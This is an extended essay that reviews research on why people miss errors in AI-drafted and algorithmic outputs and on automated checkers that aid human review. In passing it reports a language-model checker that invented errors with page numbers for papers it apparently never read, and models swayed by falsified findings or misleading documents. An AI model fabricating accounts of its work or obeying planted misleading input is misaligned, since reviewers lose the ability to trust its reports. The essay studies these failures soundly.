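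Some omissions take much longer to find than others, however. A doctor who thinks to check can see in a few seconds that a letter lacks advice to go to the emergency department. Reviewers miss this kind of omission because they don't think of the question, and more time would help them little. Finding an unfamiliar appellate decision can take an afternoon, so reviewers miss that kind mostly for lack of time.

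### Which explanation fits which error

Readers seem to miss fabricated citations because they do not check them. People usually cannot tell whether a case exists just by reading a well-formed citation carefully, and many of the lawyers who filed invented cases never looked them up. The NeurIPS reviewers even passed references to papers by "Firstname Lastname", which anyone who read them would have recognized as fake.

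The prose may still affect whether people check a text, because some, like those in Kelley's survey, check when a result looks suspicious. But requiring someone to look up every citation works however convincing the text is.

The physicians in Biro's experiment needed no outside source to catch the errors, and faulty drafts were not rare. Advice about a stomach virus fits the topic of a sick child, much as burial fits the topic of a plane crash. The Moses illusion and anchoring therefore seem to explain these misses better than the effort of checking does.

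Some of the physicians may not have recognized ketoacidosis. Experiments on the Moses illusion usually rule out ignorance by testing people's knowledge of the facts, and researchers who plant errors in clinical drafts could do the same.

Both kinds of failure probably contribute when readers miss a misrepresented source. Reading *Washington* would have taken Howe time, and he had little reason for doubt because it was a real decision on the right subject.

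### The case for workload and incentives

People may miss errors because checking is tedious, they have other work, and they rarely face consequences for missing one, rather than because coherent prose makes errors harder to notice. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in papers written by people, and they had little to gain from finding more.

Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour files a brief with 20 citations. If one citation in 200 is invented, the brief has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If somebody catches the problem half the time and the fine is $3,000, the median in Vaquill AI's data on US lawyers, skipping the check costs the lawyer about $140 on average. Looking up all 20 citations takes $200 worth of time, so a lawyer who cared only about fines would not check. Most lawyers also care about their clients, their reputation and their license,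 but the calculation shows that a lawyer might leave a brief unchecked even if the text did little to deceive them.

This account explains well why readers miss fabricated citations. It explains less well why they miss errors when they are looking for them and have the information they need. Under those conditions, the clinicians in Bedi's study still missed half of the omissions. People also fall for the Moses illusion when all they have to do is read one sentence.

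Experiments on motivation also give the account only partial support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward. When Kunar and colleagues had people sign a pledge before searching, the pledge reduced the effect of rarity in searches for letters but not in searches for cancers in mammograms. A lawyer's signature on a brief is also a kind of pledge, and the court cases show that lawyers sometimes sign without checking.

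Spending more time on a text may not help readers much either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, most with help from explanations or retrieved passages. The time they took barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.10). But they may have spent longer on harder claims, which would hide a benefit of extra time.

Workload and incentives probably explain most fabricated citations, and reading habits explain a larger share of the errors that people read without noticing. To measure the two separately, researchers could give reviewers either a rough or a polished version of the same faulty document, and either ten minutes or an hour to check it. If reviewers given an hour still missed more errors in the polished version, lack of time could not be the whole explanation.

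## Is a wrong score easier to catch than a wrong sentence?

Public agencies often give their staff a risk score, a single number by which an algorithm rates a case, and rely on them to notice when it is wrong. The evidence suggests that a wrong score is easier to catch than a false sentence in a long draft mainly when the score is surprising and the person knows something the algorithm did not use. Without those advantages, people follow wrong scores about as readily as they accept wrong prose.

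### One benefits case, two errors

Suppose a benefits office rates each claimant's risk of fraud from 1 to 20. One woman has received housing support for nine years, reported every change in her income and never had an overpayment, yet she gets a 19. Her caseworker knows the scale and the file, so the number looks wrong immediately. The caseworker has only one number to question and can compare it with an impression of the claimant formed independently of the algorithm.

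Suppose a language model drafts a three-page letter refusing to hear the same woman's appeal against a cut in her payments. She had 30 days from March 2 to appeal, so her deadline was April 1. Her appeal arrived on March 27, but the letter gives the date as April 7, six days after the deadline. The letter's other 39 checkable claims are right. April 7 doesn't look odd, and the refusal follows logically from it, so the false date gives the caseworker a reason to accept the wrong decision.

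If each of the 40 claims independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that such a letter contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

A caseworker who checks 10 of the 40 claims at random has a 25% chance of finding an error if there is only one. She would have to check 36 for a 90% chance. Even if the first 10 claims are right, there is still a 45% chance of an error among the other 30.

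The score is less simple than this arithmetic suggests, because an algorithm calculates it from many facts about a case, and any of them may be wrong. If the 19 was calculated from 40 records that are each right 98% of the time, there is also a 55% chance that at least one is false, but the caseworker sees only the total.

It is also harder to show that a score is wrong than that an appeal's arrival date is wrong, because this kind of score describes how often something happens in a group. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, shows the screen that workers see, which displays the highest score for any child in the case above a chart of how often children at each score enter foster care within two years. If 30% of claimants with a score of 19 committed fraud, most claimants with that score are honest, so a clean record does not prove that the 19 is a mistake.

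### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

The best evidence that people can resist wrong scores comes from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the children are to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

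A software fault filled in zeros for some facts about the families, so the displayed scores sometimes differed from what the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They had good reason to investigate the underrated cases, since more than half of those investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% of investigations of the other cases.

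De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The benefits claimant's 19 most resembles the mistaken flags, and workers still acted on more than half of them.

Some overrides were unrelated to the fault, since workers also overrode many correct flags. If a fifth of the flags were mistaken, and we count every override as a detection, d′ is about 0.3. That is half the figure for the lay readers who questioned a chatbot in Recchia's experiment. The comparison is rough because most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and flagging a case at 18 when it should have scored 17 is a minor error.

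Workers could also depart from a score without doubting it. They had heard the caller, could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history, and had learned the job before the score existed. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underrated families. As a group, though, the workers did take the scores into account. Among cases that deserved a flag, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterward.

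The study shows that people with good information of their own can make sound decisions despite a wrong score. It does not show that the workers recognized the score as wrong, and the researchers' discussion implies that they did not discover the fault itself.

### Radiologists who saw wrong categories

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

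| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong advice was a single category on a scale that every radiologist in the study knew, and the mammogram that contradicted it was on the screen. The very experienced group, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong answer more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

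The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it is measured from their accuracy with right suggestions. The experiment had no condition without AI. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that did have this baseline. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Expertise protected these readers,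 but there were so few of them that another group of experts might do worse.

The call workers probably did better than the radiologists partly because they had information the algorithm lacked. A caller may describe a child's injuries, which aren't in the county's database. A radiologist looks at the same image that the AI has supposedly read, so a disagreement is about whose reading is better, and a less experienced radiologist may reasonably doubt their own.

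The tasks also differed. The radiologists had to choose a category, and the AI suggested one. The call workers weighed the score with several other considerations to make a separate decision.

### When people know no more than the algorithm

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, and about half of the participants also saw an algorithm's estimates. The profiles contained the five facts the algorithm used, such as age and prior arrests, plus the defendant's race and gender, so participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked.

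The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, and scored every estimate as

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. Participants averaged 0.756 without the algorithm and 0.786 with it, but the algorithm alone averaged 0.807. They gave its estimate a weight of 0.61, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means copying it. Copying it every time would have given better results.

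Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were also not detectably related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. They went above its estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. A person who overrides a score can therefore introduce an error.

These were lay people, and a judge might do better, but a judge who saw only the same few facts would also have no way to tell which estimates were wrong. Even the outcome of a case is weak evidence, because a defendant whose risk was correctly estimated at 30% may still miss court.

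Green and Chen also ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each prediction. They still could not tell how accurate the algorithm was, and their own predictions got worse, apparently because they began to guess 0% or 100%.

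### Plausible and implausible errors

The benefits example compares a surprising number with an unsurprising date. A caseworker notices the 19 because it is implausible, and could notice an implausible sentence for the same reason. A fair comparison has to use a wrong score and a wrong sentence that are equally implausible.

| | Score | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | A 19 for a claimant with nine clean years | "We received your appeal on February 7", before the decision it challenges |
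| Plausible | A 12 that should have been a 7 | "We received your appeal on April 7", when it arrived on March 27 |

An implausible error is probably easier to catch in a score than in a sentence. A caseworker can hardly miss a single number at the top of the screen but may never read the third page of a letter. The NeurIPS reviewers similarly overlooked placeholder names in reference lists.

When the error is plausible, a wrong score is no easier to catch than a wrong sentence, and can be harder. The caseworker has no reason to doubt a score of 12, and nothing to look up if she does. She has no more reason to doubt a sentence saying the appeal arrived on April 7, but she can check that date against the office's records.

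Scores might still be easier to check if their errors are more often implausible. A zero in the wrong field can give a high-risk family a low score, while a language model that lacks a date will usually make up a believable one. The Allegheny data offer only limited support for this, since most of the displayed scores were close to correct. But some were off by more than 12 points, and when a high-risk case's score was that much too low, workers investigated it about as often as a correctly flagged case.

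### Reasons that a reviewer can check

A letter that explains its conclusion also shows the reviewer where to look. The refusal depends on when the office made its decision, how long the claimant had to appeal, and when the appeal arrived. A caseworker who checks those three facts will always find the error, whereas one who checks ten claims chosen at random would usually miss it. The claimant can check them too, and she may have a post office receipt. If the office sent her only a fraud score, she would have no particular fact to dispute.

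The Allegheny tool displayed none of the facts behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing them might have exposed the fault. For example, a worker who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family she had dealt with twice would have known something was wrong. But the researchers also suggest that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, which would have made errors harder to catch.

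Experiments that give people the same advice with and without reasons have mostly found that the reasons do little to help them catch errors. In the larger experiment by Green and Chen, one group saw only the algorithm's estimate, and another also saw which facts had raised or lowered it. The explanations did not make people's predictions significantly more accurate. They did lead people to rely more on better estimates when judging loans, but not when judging defendants. The loan result was the only such success among ten combinations of task and presentation, so it could easily be due to chance.

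Written explanations have done no better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested two kinds of written explanation against no explanation with about 200 people, and found no significant difference in how often they followed wrong advice. Some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Others, who had no explanation, said that a number showing the system's uncertainty made them more skeptical. Both kinds of information evidently help some people, but not enough to change the average.

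One reason may be that people often don't read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had people predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside the explanation. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it.

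In that task, the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all tasks, they spent about 46% less time on a suggestion that matched their own answer. A caseworker who already expects to refuse an appeal may likewise skim the reasons for refusing it, and she is most likely to accept an error there.

Careful readers can also accept flawed reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations helped people notice that an AI's decision was wrong. When the decision was right but the explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the flaw instead of doubting the AI. So if the claimant's appeal really had been late, a reviewer might leave a false statement elsewhere in the letter, and it could harm her later if another official relied on it.

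The case for prose is strongest when the reviewer must check particular facts and has access to the sources. Written reasons make such a check possible, but the experiments suggest that most people won't do it just because reasons are given. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

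### The same error as a number and as text

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people identical wrong advice as a number in one condition and as prose in another, though several studies come close.

Spillner's participants saw the same reasons presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. They spent about four times as long on a suggestion with a text explanation as on one with no explanation, and about three times as long on one with a bar chart. But the advice itself was always a choice between two outcomes, so the experiment varied only the form of the reasons.

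Two other studies presented numbers and words together, so their designs cannot separate the effects of the two. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), participants saw an AI's prediction of a person's risk of reoffending, on a scale from 1 to 10, with an explanation of about 50 words. Their own scores shifted by more than a point on average. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar design in breast imaging, where trainee doctors saw a numeric risk and a written interpretation that was sometimes wrong.

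Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, had four Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding, either as structured data from an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The most advanced model changed 1 of 13 correct answers after seeing the data and 10 after seeing the radiologist's sentence.

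The prose also carried a human expert's authority, so this result does not show that prose misleads more than data. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, and the false finding was worded the same way in both versions. The weakest model changed most of its correct answers in both cases. The result also does not show whether people would react like any of these models.

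Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy. A test of numbers against prose also needs to keep the content the same and vary only the format, which is harder because a paragraph usually contains more information than a number.

Researchers could handle this by giving three groups of caseworkers the same wrong recommendation in different forms: "17 out of 20", "high risk of fraud", and "high risk of fraud" followed by a paragraph of reasons. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of using words, and comparing the last two would show the effect of reasons. Each group would also need some correct recommendations so that researchers could count false alarms. Beforehand, a separate group would have to confirm that the number and the phrase seem equally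 believable. To test the effect of length, a fourth group of caseworkers could receive the false reason among 39 true statements, as in the refusal letter.

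## Automated error checkers and aids for human reviewers

Language models can find most of the errors that researchers plant in a paper or a legal brief, often for less than a dollar per document. They are much worse at finding omissions and the kinds of mistakes that lead scientists to withdraw a paper, and some flag more correct statements than wrong ones. People still have to judge the flags, and experiments suggest that they do this better when the software shows them evidence than when it gives them a verdict.

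### Looking things up and reading critically

Software can look for errors in two ways. One is to compare each reference or claim with a source, such as a library database. This is suited to finding fabricated citations, and also wrong facts if the software has access to the right records. The other is to give a language model the whole text and tell it to find mistakes. This is suited to finding faulty inferences and contradictions, such as the conflicting counts of 48 and 84 streets in the speed-limit report.

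A model can also catch a wrong fact through critical reading if it has learned the correct one. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* had no search tool, but it flagged that a paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. A model is much less likely to have learned an obscure fact, such as one city's collision count for last year.

Tools that automatically look up references still make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested four other tools besides RefChecker on their 104 references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 20 of the 71 sound references, but it missed 15 of the 33 problematic ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this small test. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences, which may have made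 its results worse.

Many newer checkers combine the two methods. A language model reads the text, decides what to look up, opens the sources and reports its findings. Developers call this kind of multi-step system an agent.

### Planted errors in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 open-access psychology papers. Models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important sentences. Litvak then tested general language models and two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, on the final set. The table shows selected results.

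| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the 10 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments unrelated to the planted errors were correct. Some of them probably point to real flaws in the original papers. The systems that found more errors also made more comments, so the ranking may partly reflect how readily each system flags problems.

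All the systems together found 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times added nothing, but different models often found different errors, so adding another company's model is more useful than rerunning the first. Using more systems also gives reviewers more to read. The 11 systems on Litvak's full list made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many must overlap.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan filed before the study). A careful reviewer would ask for the missing information, because without it a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that gave the results they wanted.

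These scores depend on how subtle Litvak made the errors, so 71% is not a general detection rate. However, Litvak notes that researchers at the University of Chicago got 71.6% with papers from eight fields. Litvak tested models from June 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones.

*To Err Is Human* also measured false alarms. Its checker used GPT-5 twice, first to list possible mistakes in a paper and then to discard the doubtful ones. The researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 (83.2%). This figure may overstate the checker's precision, both because the researchers judged the flags themselves and because they took them only from papers in which the checker had reported at least one serious mistake. In the separate test with planted errors, the checker found 60% of 90 errors. It found 66.7% of those in formulas and 55.9% of those in prose, but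 there were so few errors of each type that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Planted errors are easier than real ones

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested one system on both kinds of error. The system used Claude Sonnet 4 to read each paper in three passes before writing a review. When the researchers altered a paper to contradict one of its main claims, at least one of four reviews caught the contradiction more than 70% of the time. The system did worse on contradictions about minor details.

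The researchers then gave the system papers that scientists had withdrawn because of an error. Its reviews raised a concern similar to the stated reason in 26% of cases and matched the reason exactly in 16%. The drop may be partly due to the subject matter, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics and the system was designed for machine learning papers. But models also did poorly in an earlier test, a 2025 study cited in *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026). The study used 83 published papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's flags were correct.

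Errors that lead to a retraction are harder to detect than average, since the authors and usually the reviewers have already missed them. A checker could therefore detect more than 26% of the errors in a fresh AI draft, which nobody has reviewed yet, but it would be rash to assume the 70% that the same system achieved on planted contradictions.

The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large on 55 conference submissions with 145 planted errors. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. Both models are now old, so the near doubling is more informative than the rates themselves.

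A model's performance can vary widely by type of error. Given only the text and ordinary instructions, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the numbers that contradicted other numbers in the paper. Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show the opposite. About half of the reviews based on text alone also described figures that the models had not received.

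### A checker that made up its findings

Parekh and colleagues planted typos, reversed claims and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir" in academic papers, then told the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 planted errors in single documents and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In 48 further documents, it found 4 of 144, or 2.8%. For many of those documents, it also reported errors that were not there, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and explanations.

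Larger batches seem unlikely to have caused this collapse, although the researchers describe it that way. They sent the 48 documents in six batches of eight, only one document more than in a small batch where the model found 15 of 21 errors. The model had to fetch every document from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to open some. If so, it invented findings for papers it had never read, which is arguably more worrying than overload.

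Requiring the checker to quote each faulty passage would have exposed the invented findings, because a program can search the document for the quotation and reject the finding if it isn't there. A match doesn't show that the quoted passage is wrong, and the search can't reveal that the checker skipped a document. To test for skipped documents, a reviewer could plant a few errors and see whether the checker reports them.

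### Citations in legal briefs

Princeton researchers built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal passages, to test whether AI can check citations. Most of the passages come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers altered citations in half of those. Some altered citations lead to no case, and others pair one case's name with another case's citation. The rest give a wrong page number, change a quotation or misstate what the court decided.

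Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report in *Who Checks the Citations?* that GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without searching and 84.4% as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, but only 40.8% of the agent's flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, found fewer errors with the newer model Opus 4.8 (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right.

Whether GPT-5 or Claude Code is better depends on how much checking a lawyer can do afterward. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, far more than in a typical brief. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and one is false. If each flag corresponds to one citation and the false-alarm rates carry over, GPT-5 would have an 84% chance of finding the false citation and would also flag about 40 correct ones. Claude Code would have a 63% chance and would flag about 6 correct ones. A lawyer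 who looked up only Claude Code's flags would save a great deal of work but have a 37% chance of missing the false citation.

Some of the flags counted as false alarms were presumably correct. GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors that the human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as writing "216" for "276" in a volume number.

The results also varied by type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, in which the researchers had replaced only one or two words with synonyms. A person would struggle to notice such a change without comparing the two texts word by word. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misstated decisions but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

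Much of the trouble with page numbers comes from limited access to the cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that no free American service has every court opinion and that free copies often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

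Gaps in a database also cause false alarms. For 132 correct citations in the test, a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of opinions, returned no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched elsewhere. A better model can make up for some missing data, but it can't confirm a page number that appears only in a commercial database. CanLII, a free collection, covers courts across Canada, but Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't allow automated agents.

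The passages were also much shorter than real filings. They had a median of two citations, whereas one of the briefs had more than 1,000. Even on these short passages, GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps 29.5% of the time, sometimes after repeating searches that had already failed.

### Clinical records

The strongest results concern real errors in human-written radiology reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, 4.6% of which contained an error identifiable from the text. The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained an error.

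The researchers then gave 300 of the faulty reports to three radiologists. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 320 of the 335 errors, compared with 223, 178 and 152 for the radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. The comparison favors the model somewhat, because the radiologists didn't have the images or patient histories they would normally use, and an error they noticed but put in the wrong category counted as a miss. Two senior radiologists made the answer key by reading the same text, so the model would not be penalized for missing an error that they had missed too.

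Qwen3 found 96% of the omissions, but here an omission meant that one part of the report mentioned a finding and another part left it out, which a model can detect by comparing the two parts. If the radiologist overlooked a tumor in the image, no part of the report would mention it, and the study didn't count that as an error. The high detection rate therefore may not contradict Litvak's results, although it seems to.

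*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) tested checkers on newer models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote entries in simulated patient records, some of which contained a misleading document. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of attempts produced a serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. Adding fixed rules, such as requiring cited sources to exist and be current, lowered the rate to 16.7%, though the change could be due to chance. Adding a second model, Gemma-4-31B, to check each entry before it was final lowered it to 13.2%.

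Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the serious errors. About two thirds of the entries they blocked were fine, but the model that wrote each one still had to revise it. That is a minor problem when software does the revising. If the blocked entries went to a busy doctor instead, the doctor might soon start approving them without reading them.

### Verdicts and evidence

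Early attempts to help human reviewers gave them another model's opinion. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. The teams did report fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, so people still helped by rejecting false alarms.

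*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Default Assistant, a tool that helps court attorneys in Los Angeles review debt cases. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can request a default judgment, and the attorneys must check that the request meets the legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case, and a file averages 55 pages. The tool uses GPT-4.1 to recommend whether a case meets each requirement, and it shows quotations from the file as evidence.

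Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. In 204 paired comparisons, students with the assistant were about 94% accurate, compared with 88% without it (a difference of 5.3 percentage points), so they made a little over half as many errors. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

Before the assistant writes its explanation, GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables that bear on a requirement. A program then searches for them in the original file and discards any it can't find, so the model can't support its answer with an invented quotation. The student sees the recommendation, the quotation and a link to the page. To check a claim about the last payment, for example, the student can read one sentence instead of searching through 55 pages.

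Accuracy rose more when reviewers had to search for the relevant information. It rose from 78% to 88% for the date of the last payment, which may be anywhere in the exhibits, but only from 90% to 91% for consistency between the creditor's two requests, which a reviewer can check by comparing two known places.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the links, because no group received the recommendations without links. Other experiments suggest that the links matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

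Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of help in checking 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

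Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, which implies that they were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. When they also saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they followed the verdict too often. As people gained practice, however, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the verdicts made them less accurate. A hospital or law firm that tests such an aid on beginners may therefore overestimate how much it will help the same staff a few months later.

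Quoted evidence can also mislead reviewers, because a quotation can easily make a requirement look satisfied when a problem lies on another page. Law students with the Default Assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. They found 12 of the 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, while students without it found 13, a difference too small to mean anything by itself.

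### Marking doubtful passages

Some tools highlight the parts of a text that are most likely to be wrong. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an early experiment on shopping questions in which people made more accurate choices when colors showed how confident the model was. They were also much more likely to look for more information about answers the model was unsure of.

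*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three aids for people taking advice from GPT-4o: highlighting uncertain words, a warning to check the answer, and advice that left the answer implicit. The 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting had the least effect on how much they relied on the advice. In general, the aids made people follow less bad advice but also less good advice.

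The tasks may explain the difference. Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine couldn't answer, so participants couldn't look up the highlighted words. In the shopping experiment, the colors showed people which facts to check, and they were able to check them. Marking should therefore help more with details a reader can look up, such as a dose or a citation, than with a line of reasoning.

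The study closest to professional review is *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen students each checked two long AI-generated texts and could investigate only five statements in each. One version of the software rated how well supported each sentence was. The other, U-Lens, marked specific doubtful details, ranked them and explained what might be wrong.

With U-Lens, participants spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements, compared with 1.75 with the simpler ratings. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their final judgments were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but with so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. Thirteen participants said the marks drew their attention to details they would have taken for granted, such as a birthplace.

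Six participants worried about reading only the marked parts, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. The accuracy figures cover only the statements that people chose to check, so they can't show whether reading this way led anyone to miss an error elsewhere. Both versions contained markings, so the study doesn't show whether people would have found more errors in text with no markings.

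### Deliberate errors in police reports

Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras, sells Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Departments can turn on a setting that inserts deliberate errors into the drafts to test whether officers read them before signing. Axon does not appear to have published how many of these errors officers catch, or whether the setting leads them to catch more real errors.

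Inserting test errors into reports is promising because it measures how well officers review during ordinary work, when they don't know which report contains a test. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Test errors also make errors more common, which might counteract the tendency to overlook rare targets.

The value of a test with planted errors depends on which errors are used. An officer who deletes a planted sentence about a giraffe has shown that he read that sentence, but he might still miss an error that says the wrong man held the knife. Realistic errors would make a better test, but they are dangerous in a document that could send someone to prison, so the software would have to remove every one the officer missed before the report is filed.

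One officer's score also takes a long time to become reliable. If an officer catches 15 of 20 test errors, the officer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. A department would learn more by combining the scores of all its officers. It could find out whether the tests improve the reports by turning the setting on for a random half of its officers and comparing a sample of each group's signed reports with the video.

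### What the aids miss, and trusting them too much

Each aid would leave some of the errors in the speed-limit report untouched.

| Aid | An error it could leave |
|---|---|
| Looking up references | The neighbouring city's study, which is real but doesn't show that injuries fell |
| Critical reading by a model | The wrong collision count, if nothing else in the report contradicts it |
| Links to the evidence | A faulty conclusion from figures that the links confirm |
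| Marks on doubtful passages | A false quotation that the model is confident about |
| Deliberate test errors | Any real error, unless the test makes the official read more carefully |

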